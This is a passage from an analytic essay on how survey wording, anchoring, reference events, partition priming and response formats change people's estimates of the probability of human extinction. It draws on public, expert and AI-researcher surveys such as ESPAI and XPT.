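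The median would be 1% in both cases. The public's results are medians, so answers of 50% can't have caused much of the drop, unless answers were so divided that removing a few high ones moved the median from one group to the other.

Discarding every 50 wouldn't remove all the guesses. *What can we learn from the fifties?* estimates that at least 30% of uninformative answers in survey data are numbers other than 50. Some people who typed 5% for extinction may have had no more idea than those who typed 50%.

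The middle of the scale may also influence people who do have a view. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that many people in the UK greatly overestimated the risk of death for an infected person with no risk factors, putting it at around 5–20%. One explanation it offers is that an "average" risk feels like 50%, or the middle of a slider. A person who starts there and moves down until the risk seems well below average could easily stop at 10% without considering whether the risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

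### Equal ratios that feel different

The size of the numbers in a ratio can also affect how likely an event seems. Denes-Raj and colleagues ran three experiments on this effect, which psychologists call the ratio bias. People judged an unlikely event as less likely when its probability was written with small numbers, such as 1 in 20, than with larger ones, such as 10 in 200, even though both equal 5%. People may pay more attention to the first number than to the ratio, so 10 chances seem like more than 1.

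Research on health communication has produced the opposite result, known as the 1-in-X effect. People thought their risk of catching a disease was higher when it was written as "1 in X", such as "1 in 20", than when the same risk was written with a larger first number, such as "5 in 100". The format also affected their decisions about their health, and people who were good with numbers were no less susceptible. It isn't obvious why the two lines of research disagree, but a patient who reads "1 in 20" may picture one particular person falling ill and find that more alarming than a proportion of a crowd.

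In all of these experiments, people read a probability that someone else had chosen, whereas respondents in the extinction survey had to produce their own. The findings carry over only if people choose a number partly by how it feels, for example by trying out values of X until one seems right. In that case, the 1-in-X effect would reverse direction and lower estimates given in that format, as happened with the public sample. If "1 in 20" feels more likely than 5%, someone who feels the risk is about 5% will need a larger X, perhaps 30 or 50, to express that feeling.

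The ratio bias would lead people to give lower estimates as percentages than in the 1-in-X format, which is the opposite of what the institute found. A percentage is a number out of 100, so 5% is "5 in 100", which should feel more likely than "1 in 20". People who choose by feeling would then pick a lower percentage to match how likely the event seems to them.

Researchers could test whether feelings of this kind matter by showing each respondent their own percentage as odds. Someone who had typed 5% would read "You said that there is a 1 in 20 chance of human extinction by 2100. Would you like to change your answer?" Respondents would see no list of rare events and no new scale, so if many of them lowered their estimates sharply, the most likely reason would be how the number sounded. A control group should see their original percentages again and be asked the same question.

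### Which mechanisms could produce six orders of magnitude?

Only the first two mechanisms could plausibly account for most of the public's drop. Position on the scale could produce a gap of any size, because researchers can make a logarithmic scale as long as they like. But this extrapolates from Slovic and Monahan's experiments, where the lists went down only to "less than 1 in 1,000" and changed estimates by factors of about two to five. It is unknown whether estimates would keep falling on a scale that went down to 1 in 100 million.

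Reluctance to type 0 could produce almost as large a gap. A person who believes the probability is 1 in 15 million but types 1% to avoid typing 0 is off by 5.2 orders of magnitude. But this explains the gap only if about half of the public believed in a probability that small and still typed 5% or more. It seems more likely that they had no particular probability in mind.

Answers of 50% could change a mean by a factor of a few but would usually not change the median. The ratio bias and the 1-in-X effect are probably no larger. The experiments on them compared ways of writing the same probability, and to explain the drop, these effects would have to make 1 in 15 million feel as likely as 5%. Sampling alone would not produce a gap between formats. It could contribute indirectly, by producing a first answer of several percent that people abandon once they can compare it with lightning deaths.

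## How far do reference events and supplied numbers pull an estimate?

Before filling in X, the graduates in the public survey read ten probabilities, any of which could have acted as an anchor. On the usual account of anchoring, people who don't know a quantity start from a number they have at hand and adjust it until it seems plausible. They tend to stop too soon, so their answer stays too close to the starting number. Researchers can measure this by giving two groups different starting numbers and comparing their answers.

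### The 1978 study of lethal events

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested how a supplied number affects estimates of deaths from rare and common causes. They recruited 74 people through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper and gave them a list of 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to all diseases combined, which killed about 1.7 million people a year. They told 40 participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth. Everyone then estimated the yearly deaths from the remaining 40 causes, and could revise their answers until the whole list looked consistent.

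After dropping four people with extremely high or low answers, Lichtenstein and colleagues compared the groups' geometric means. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the answers, so a few enormous guesses have less effect on it than on an ordinary mean. The group with the higher anchor gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate after "50,000 motor accident deaths" | Estimate after "1,000 electrocutions" | Ratio of estimates |
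|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 2.0 |
| Appendicitis | 902 | 880 | 416 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 2.1 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 2.3 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 1.2 |

One anchor was 50 times the other, and the two groups' estimates for the typical cause differed by a factor of 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the estimates was about a fifth of the gap between the anchors (0.32 versus 1.7 orders of magnitude). The effect was larger for rare causes. The typical ratio between the two groups' estimates was about 4 for the eight causes that killed fewer than 20 people a year, and about 1.1 for the most common causes.

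The public's median estimate fell by 5.88 orders of magnitude, and these figures allow a rough guess at how much of that fall anchoring could explain. Suppose people start from 50% when they answer in percentages, and from 1 in 10 million, the rarest example on the institute's list, when they fill in X. Those starting points are 6.7 orders of magnitude apart. If a fifth of that gap carried over to the answers, as it did for the typical cause of death, the answers would differ by 1.3 orders of magnitude. At the rate for the rarest causes, they would differ by 2.4.

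So anchoring as strong as in 1978 would account for less than half of the drop. Anchoring may well be stronger for extinction, because students know something about strokes and car crashes, while nobody has experienced human extinction. But some of the 1978 participants were guessing too, since few people can have had much idea how many Americans die from vitamin poisoning, and even there the ratio was only 5.4.

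The anchors hardly changed how people ranked the causes. The correlation between the logarithms of the two groups' estimates was 0.98. Both groups thought tornadoes killed several times as many people as lightning, although lightning killed slightly more.

### Why the estimates were too close together

Both groups overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The true figures covered 6.2 orders of magnitude, from vitamin poisoning, which killed about one person a year, to all diseases combined. The estimates covered only 2.5 orders of magnitude in the group with the higher anchor and 3.3 in the other. The higher-anchor group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year, and the other group switched, less clearly, at about 250.

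Anchoring could cause this compression if people start from a middling number for every cause and adjust too little from it. It could also occur if people judge how common a cause is by how many examples they can recall, and recall roughly the same number for every cause.

Lichtenstein and colleagues rejected the simpler explanation that people dislike writing very large or very small numbers. They asked another group how many times more common one English word was than another, with true ratios of up to about 6,000, and the answers were, if anything, too large. Those participants knew the words from reading English every day, so people probably compressed the ratios for causes of death because they knew little about those causes.

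People overestimated deaths from botulism by a factor of 44 in one group and 190 in the other. If the chance of extinction is also tiny, people are likely to overestimate it too. But the study doesn't show whether the chance is that small or closer to that of dying from heart disease.

Choosing an anchor raises the same problem. The group that heard about electrocution was more accurate on all ten causes that killed fewer than 100 people a year, while the group that heard about motor accidents was more accurate on 13 of the 14 causes that killed between 1,500 and 40,000. Both anchors were accurate figures, but which one helped more depended on how many people the cause killed. A researcher who wants to give people a helpful anchor for extinction would therefore need to know roughly how likely extinction is.

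### Equal shares among the options

A question can supply a starting point without mentioning a number. People who know very little about a subject often start by treating every option as equally likely, so they give two options 50% each and ten options 10% each. The wording of a question can change how many options they think of, even when the event stays the same. Psychologists call this partition priming.

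The psychologists Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated this effect in 2003, in *Partition priming in judgment under uncertainty*. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions are equivalent, but the first brings to mind two options (Sunday will be hotter, or it won't), while the second brings to mind seven, one for each day, so an equal share is about 14%.

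Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, summarise the results of the original studies, most of which they repeated. In the first original study, 94 people answered three questions of this type, about the weather, a lacrosse league and a share price. When the wording suggested many options, 49% of the answers matched an equal share among them, compared with 19% when it suggested two.

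The effect persisted when people had some relevant knowledge. Another 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and learned that the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants. Their median estimate of the applicant's chances was 40% with the two-option wording and 23% with the wording that drew attention to the other applicants.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the second type of wording just makes any event sound less likely by asking whether the warmest day of the week would fall between Monday and Friday. Dividing the probability equally among seven days gives this event 71%, while dividing it between two options gives 50%. As predicted, the mean answer rose from 61% with the first wording to 72% with the second.

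Ding and Feldman registered their methods in advance and tested 603 Americans, far more than the original studies had.

| Event | Equal share among many options | Median with two-option wording | Median with many-option wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 14% | 23.75% | 15% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM's share price rises more than any other in an index of 30 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
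| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| The applicant gets the job | 10% | 70% | 50% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction, but the difference for IBM's share price was not statistically significant. Ding and Feldman count this as a mostly successful replication, with weaker effects than the original in every case except the job offer, which had a similar effect. They may have weakened some of the effects by also asking everyone to estimate the chance that each event would *not* happen, which put two options in front of both groups.

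The original result that did not replicate at all came from Fox and Rottenstreich's offer of either $10 for certain or $50 if one company's shares rose more than any others in the index. With the two-option wording, 23% of people took the gamble, and 11% did with the other wording. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, but their choice was hypothetical, while some of the original participants received real money.

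None of the medians in the replication changed by more than a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude), which is far too little to explain the public's drop. Both versions of the institute's question also had the same two outcomes, extinction or survival. The wording "1 in X" could conceivably make people picture X equally likely outcomes, of which extinction is only one, but Ding and Feldman collected all their estimates as percentages, so we can't tell from their results.

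Partition priming could matter more for surveys that break extinction down by cause. If a survey asks people to divide 100% among survival and extinction from AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or anything else, equal shares would give each of the five options 20%, and extinction a total of 80%. People are unlikely to settle on equal shares, but if they adjust too little from 80%, they will end up with a higher total than if they had started from 50%, the equal split between extinction and survival.

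### Risk ladders

The institute's reference events resemble a risk ladder, a chart that places a risk among others, usually with more likely risks higher up. The well-known Paling perspective scale, for example, arranges familiar risks logarithmically. According to *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, the choice of comparisons can clearly influence how people perceive a risk, but there is little research on the effects of different comparisons, and studies of risk ladders have had inconsistent results.

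The spacing of a ladder matters as well as its contents. A 12% risk is 12% of the way up an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, but 87% of the way up a logarithmic ladder from 1 in 10 million to certainty. When the COVID-19 researchers showed logarithmic scales to 29 members of the public and health professionals, 21 found them confusing or unfair. One complained that the 12% had been "manipulated to look higher".

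Many interviewees also rejected comparisons that seemed unrelated to the virus. Seven out of eight found the risk of dying from seasonal flu a useful comparison, but five out of six thought accidental injuries were irrelevant. The researchers recommended describing people at different levels of risk from COVID-19, by age and health, rather than giving the chances of dying from other causes.

Lightning strikes and the chance of a newborn becoming president have even less to do with human extinction than accidents have to do with a virus, so some respondents may have ignored the list. A list of asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions would be more relevant, but it could pull estimates down just as much because every event on it would be very rare.

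A ladder could affect the extinction survey's respondents more than people reading a calculated risk, because the respondents see no other number.

### Earlier estimates as anchors

The experts and superforecasters in the XPT didn't see the list of rare events, but the background material for their questions included earlier expert estimates where any existed.

Some of the best-known estimates at the time came from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. (An existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so these should be higher than estimates of extinction alone.) Anyone who started from figures like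 these had an anchor for AI a hundred times as high as the one for nuclear war, and all three anchors were far above 1 in a million.

Participants didn't just copy such figures. The superforecasters' final median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, about a twenty-sixth of Ord's 10%. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described a superforecaster dismissing a published estimate as "one random philosopher's beliefs". But an anchor can influence people who disagree with it. The superforecasters might have said 0.01% if they had never seen an earlier estimate, and there was no comparison group without the background material to test this.

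An earlier expert estimate also differs from the lightning figure because it is evidence about the risk itself. The expert may know something the forecaster doesn't, so moving towards the expert's number can be reasonable. This makes anchoring harder to detect, since a forecaster who sensibly defers and one who adjusts too little can give the same answer.

The pull of earlier numbers also makes agreement between studies weaker evidence. Karger describes the XPT experts' estimate of 6% for extinction by 2100 as roughly in line with previous work. If the experts had already read that work, its numbers may have influenced theirs, and the two shouldn't count as independent estimates.

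### The dispute over reference events

The argument against showing people reference events is that the events bias their answers. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left, so the list largely determined their answers.

Answers given without the list can also be anchored. The reader of the announcement who called the drop strong evidence of anchoring added that it "goes both ways", because people who see a percentage question may anchor on the range from 1 to 99. Another reader thought this came from everyday experience, since we see percentages in contexts such as elections, where most probabilities are between 5% and 95%, and odds in contexts such as lotteries, where the chances are more like one in a million.

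Karger uses the same observation to argue for reference events. He thinks most people don't know what to do with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or even 1%, because little that happens on a normal day is that rare. If so, they need to see examples before they can use small numbers at all. Karger expects examples from across the whole range of probabilities to improve forecasts, but says this still has to be tested.

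In 1972, a researcher named Selvidge proposed marking a scale with familiar events to help people estimate frequencies. Selvidge had found that people were fairly good at ranking accidents and crimes by frequency but poor at giving the actual numbers, and a marked scale would let them use their ability to rank. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who describe the proposal, consider it promising, provided that people already have the marker events in the right order.

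Lightning may not meet that condition. In another of their experiments, only 37% of students knew that lightning killed more Americans than botulism, although it killed about 52 times as many. Someone who feels that extinction is "less likely than being killed by lightning" is comparing it with their own estimate of the risk from lightning, which may be far too low. When they then see 1 in 300,000 printed next to lightning, they may give a lower number for extinction without reconsidering whether it is less likely than death by lightning.

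I think the two sides are closer than they look. A list of rare events could make people realise that 5% is much more than they meant, and also determine whether they then write 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. In that case, they would be right to abandon 5%, but their new estimate would still be very unreliable.

### Bee stings and lightning

Karger demonstrated the benefits during the interview. He asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate, in the 1-in-X format, the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed that it was lower than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that lightning rarely kills people any more and that sting allergies were probably a more common cause of death, so she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger recalled the true figure as about 1 in 50,000. Her first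 guess was too low by a factor of at least 20, and her second by a factor of only 1.4.

The reference event raised Rodriguez's estimate, so reference events don't always push people towards smaller numbers. She also went well past the anchor of 1 in 300,000. If it had merely pulled her estimate towards it, she would have stopped before reaching it. Instead, she decided which of the two deaths was more likely and adjusted from there, which is how reference events are supposed to work.

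But this was one person and one question, and Karger said that they didn't know whether the method would help on average. Rodriguez gave her first answer off the cuff and thought harder about the second, so she might have improved without hearing about lightning. The example was also convenient, because lightning and stings both cause freak outdoor deaths with similar probabilities, and she had some idea of what makes one more common than the other. If Karger had mentioned the 1-in-10-million chance of a newborn becoming president, she might have been happy with her first guess. Nobody can choose an event that is known to be about as likely as human extinction, and it's hard to say what extinction and deaths from lightning have in common that would help anyone compare them.

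Her second answer may not have been the better one. Karger didn't make clear whether he meant the risk in a single year or over a lifetime. In the records from around 1970 that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, venomous bites and stings killed 23.5 per 100 million Americans per year, or about 1 in 4.3 million. Over 75 years, that adds up to about 1 in 57,000, so Karger's 1 in 50,000 was probably a lifetime figure. Rodriguez seems to have been thinking of a lifetime too. But if she had been thinking of a single year, "lower than one in a million" would have been correct, and the lifetime figure for lightning would have pulled her away from it.

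A proper test would ask many people about many events with known probabilities, and randomly vary whether the reference events' probabilities were close to the right answer or far from it. If people learn how to use small numbers from reference events, even distant ones should reduce the average error. If reference events only act as anchors, close ones should improve estimates and distant ones should worsen them, as the two anchors did in 1978.

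## How much does wording change AI researchers' answers about extinction?

The AI researchers in the ESPAI saw no list of rare events and gave all their extinction estimates as percentages. AI Impacts varied the wording instead, partly to learn how much it affects the answers.

Nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task unaided, and do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The full text is in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Respondents had to assume that such machines would one day exist and divide 100% probability among five kinds of impact on humanity: "extremely good" (with a boom in human flourishing as the example), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

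Some respondents in 2022, and nearly all in 2023, also received a randomly chosen version of a question about extinction itself. Every version begins "What probability do you put on" and then describes something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

| Question | Cause | Time limit |
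|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None |
| 100-year (2023 only) | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" |

Grace and colleagues report these results, with the long-run row showing the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome:

| Question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
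|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Long-run | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under 50% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least 50% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

For the 2022 extinction questions, the last column shows only what can be inferred from the medians. Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the 2023 figures as the share of people who answered *more* than 10%, but that can't be right for loss of control, because the median would then have been above 10%.

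### The loss-of-control anomaly

Human extinction caused by loss of control over AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the general question. Yet the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10% in both years, twice the general question's 5%.

Each researcher answered only one of the extinction questions, so no individual was inconsistent. The groups' medians can also differ by a factor of two when their answers are nearly the same. Suppose 100 people answer the general question, and 53 say 5% while 47 say 10%. The median is 5%. Another 100 people answer the loss-of-control question, and 49 say 5% while 51 say 10%. The median is 10%, although only four more people gave the higher answer.

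The real answers varied more than this but were divided in much the same way. In 2023, 47% of the general group and 51% of the loss-of-control group answered 10% or more. If ten of the 661 people in the loss-of-control group had said 5% instead of 10%, their median would have fallen below 10%. Few people choose 6%, 7%, 8% or 9% because they prefer round numbers, so a median in that region tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. On the long-run question in 2022, 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, 48% put it at 10% or more, and only about a quarter answered in between.

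AI Impacts suggests that the anomaly could be noise, since different random groups answered the two questions. The gap between 47% and 51% could well be noise, because with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the 2023 means, which were 16.2% and 19.4%. Given how widely the answers varied, it would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 means differed in the same direction by slightly more, though the groups were much smaller. So the researchers probably did rate loss of control as somewhat more likely, but the medians exaggerate the difference. Going by the means, they rated it about 1.2 or 1.3 times as likely.

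AI Impacts' other suggestion is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits our idea of a typical case. Machines escaping human control is the best-known story about how AI could end humanity. A researcher who reads "future AI advances" may think of better translation and medical scans, but the phrase "human inability to control" brings that story to mind.

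Some respondents may also have read the questions in ways that make the higher answer reasonable. They could have taken the loss-of-control question to mean "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", which leaves out the chance that humans do keep control. Or they may have seen loss of control as a failure by people rather than technology, so that the general question about "AI advances" wouldn't cover it.

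Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions, in random order and with other questions in between. If hardly anyone gave loss of control the higher probability, the gap between the groups would most likely be due to chance or to what each question brought to mind when people saw it alone. If many did, a follow-up could ask whether an extinction caused by loss of control would also count as one caused by AI advances. People who said yes could then correct their answers, while those who said no would have been estimating a different event. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide an effect of the wording, so the researchers should also compare the answers to whichever question each person saw first.

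The anomaly affects what we can conclude from the survey. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics, the survey's lead researcher argues that if one group puts the risk at 5% or more within 100 years, and another group gives at least 5% for a more specific version of the danger, then researchers must put the total risk at 5% or more (Grace, 2025). That is valid if the randomly assigned groups have similar beliefs. But by the same reasoning, the loss-of-control median implies that researchers put the total risk at 10% or more, and the people who were asked for the total said 5%.

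### A second mismatch

In 2023, the mean answer to the long-run question was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the extinction questions. The long-run question should have produced the highest estimates, because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and "extremely bad" presumably covers every outcome as bad as extinction.

The difference is likely due in part to partition priming, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options given. Respondents had to divide 100% among five categories, so an even split would give "extremely bad" 20%, compared with 50% for extinction in a yes-or-no question.

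The two kinds of question may also cover different outcomes. A commenter under *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the survey's answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. A researcher who expects machines to run the world wisely and kindly might count that as disempowerment but not as an extremely bad outcome. It seems unlikely that many respondents thought this way, but others may have classed disempowerment as "on balance bad", which could also make the answers consistent.

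Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered the long-run question and one extinction question, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised data. Anyone could therefore count how many gave mismatched answers, with a higher probability for extinction or disempowerment than for all extremely bad outcomes together.

The choice of question also affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the long-run question's mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. But the general question's mean rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the loss-of-control mean fell only from 20.5% to 19.4%. The 2022 groups that answered these last two questions were too small to rule out a modest fall.

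Small changes to the long-run question may also matter. The median probability given for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2019, other researchers surveyed authors from the same two conferences as in 2016 and 2022 and got a median of 2%, using a question that AI Impacts calls similar but not identical. Opinions could have dipped in 2019 and then recovered, but the different wording seems at least as likely to explain the lower figure.

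### Changing the event or drawing attention to it

Some of these phrases change which futures the question covers, and others only affect what respondents think about. For each phrase, we can work out how a consistent group would answer and compare that with the actual answers.

| Phrase | Effect on the event | What the estimate should do | What it did in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "within the next 100 years" | Leaves out later disasters | Fall or stay the same | Mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4% |
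| "human inability to control" | Leaves out other causes | Fall or stay the same | Mean rose from 16.2% to 19.4% |
| "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Adds outcomes that people survive | Rise or stay the same | Unknown, as every extinction question included it |
| "(e.g. human extinction)" | None, as it only gives an example | Stay the same | Unknown, as every long-run question included it |

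The mean estimate was lower with the 100-year limit, as it should be. Taken at face value, the two means imply that nearly 90% of the risk falls within the next 100 years. That is plausible if researchers expect very powerful AI this century and think the danger will be greatest when it first arrives.

The phrase about disempowerment causes more trouble because people often drop it when they repeat the results. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the 5% also covers futures in which everyone survives and humanity permanently loses control of its fate. AI Impacts included these futures deliberately, to capture any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is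 for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Several respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Grace adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may make people think of different causes. If so, the longer phrase changes both the event and what respondents pay attention to.

This also makes it harder to compare the ESPAI with the XPT, whose AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The XPT's definition of extinction didn't include disempowerment, so people with the same beliefs could answer 3% in the XPT and 5% in the ESPAI. Researchers could ask separately for the probability of extinction and then for the probability that people survive but permanently lose control.

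### Surveys of people already interested in AI risk

In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. The second asked how likely that outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

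The same people answered both questions, and many explained their numbers. One respondent gave 10% for too little research and 12% for AI not doing what people intended, because developers might ignore the research even if it succeeded. Differences like that are reasonable, since the questions describe different events. Another respondent gave 50% for unintended behaviour but said it would be more like 15% on a narrower reading of the question. Those two readings changed the answer by a factor of more than three, while the two questions' medians differed by a factor of only 1.5. A third respondent couldn't tell whether "drastically worse" included a wonderful future that might have been better still, and gave a number between the ones they would have given for each reading.

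Another survey that year asked 75 people from much the same field for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. This included disasters in which people misuse AI, so the answers should have been higher than in the smaller survey, but the median was 10%. Respondents picked from a list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal, as in Slovic and Monahan's experiments on violence. The smaller survey also had a larger share of respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff gave some of the highest answers. Among respondents who named an employer, 19% worked there, compared with 2% in this one. We can't tell how much of the gap is due to the list, the wording or the people.

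The difficulty is worse with a March 2026 survey, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which used the ESPAI's general question at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk. Among the 89 audience members who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, compared with 5% in the ESPAI.

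Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which changes the event being estimated. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that governments will restrain these companies, and puts the risk at 2% if they do and 20% if they don't. That person should answer 11% to the ESPAI's question (half of 2% plus half of 20%) and 20% to the Harvard version.

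The response options may also have raised the answers. People chose one of seven ranges, each with a description, instead of typing a number. The range "20–40%" was labelled "possible but unlikely", while "under 5%" was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". A person who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely might type 5% into an empty box, but might choose "20–40%" from this list because the label matches their view. The middle option was 40–60%, so anyone drawn to the centre of the list would also give a high answer.

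Even so, most of the tenfold difference in medians is probably due to the audience. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are likely to be worried already, and only about half of the 180 or so attendees completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares mention this self-selection, along with the added instruction, the ranges and more than two years of rapid AI progress. A February 2026 survey shows how much the answers depend on who is asked. It asked leaders and researchers at a summit on existential risk for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, which is close to the ESPAI's 100-year question. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, five times the ESPAI's.

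### Does naming extinction inflate concern?

Some AI researchers object to the ESPAI's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. According to Scientific American, he argued that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objected to questions in which respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

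The results don't support all of this. Only the long-run question has people assume that the machines will exist, and in 2023 it had the lowest mean of the four. As for van Erven's complaint, the loss-of-control question names a mechanism, though a vague one, and its answers were the highest. A more detailed scenario might have raised them further by making extinction easier to imagine, or lowered them by giving researchers something specific to doubt.

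Dietterich's main objection is harder to assess. In the same article, Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Grace's later *FAQ* defends the survey at greater length, focusing mostly on who took part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. Half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday dangers before the survey mentioned extinction.

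These points make it unlikely that worried people took the survey in disproportionate numbers or that sceptics quit partway through. But Dietterich's objection would apply even to a perfectly representative sample if reading the word "extinction" makes people take the possibility more seriously than they otherwise would. Grace also points out that the four questions got similar answers, but all four mention human extinction, so the similarity can't show whether mentioning it affects the answers.

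In Grace's survey, respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. If the questions affected answers by introducing a new idea, these respondents should have been affected most, since the others had met the idea before. Perhaps they would have given lower numbers than everyone else without the prompt, and the wording raised their median to 5%. Still, I think the matching medians make a large wording effect less likely.

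AI Impacts could test Dietterich's claim by removing "(e.g. human extinction)" from the long-run question for a random half of respondents. If the example inflates concern, people who see it should give "extremely bad" outcomes a higher probability. AI Impacts could also run a partial test on the 2023 data by comparing the half who answered questions about everyday dangers first with the half who didn't.

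### What researchers worry about when nobody mentions extinction

Surveys can also avoid suggesting extinction by letting people name their own worries. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to as many as three.

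Only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues describe the result as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers. They also criticise the ESPAI for demanding probabilities, which they say reveal little about how uncertain researchers are or how much their views vary.

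This 3.4% is the share of replies that mentioned a particular worry, not a probability, so comparing it with the ESPAI's 5% doesn't show whether an open question produces a lower estimate. Even if every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5%, the share who named it as their greatest worry could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Many might name misinformation because it is already happening, or job losses because they have children about to start work. A researcher who gives extinction a chance of 1 in 1,000 might still name it because nothing else would be as bad.

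The share also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4.0% of replies were about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, and 1.0% were about humanity losing its power to act. The ESPAI's phrase covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so some of these replies might belong with the 3.4%. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4% of replies, or less if some replies fell into more than one. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of the larger group worried about control.

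In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three risks that most concerned them from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, but only twentieth when experts rated the severity of each risk. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so different people produced the two rankings, but it would clearly be unsafe to infer one ranking from the other.

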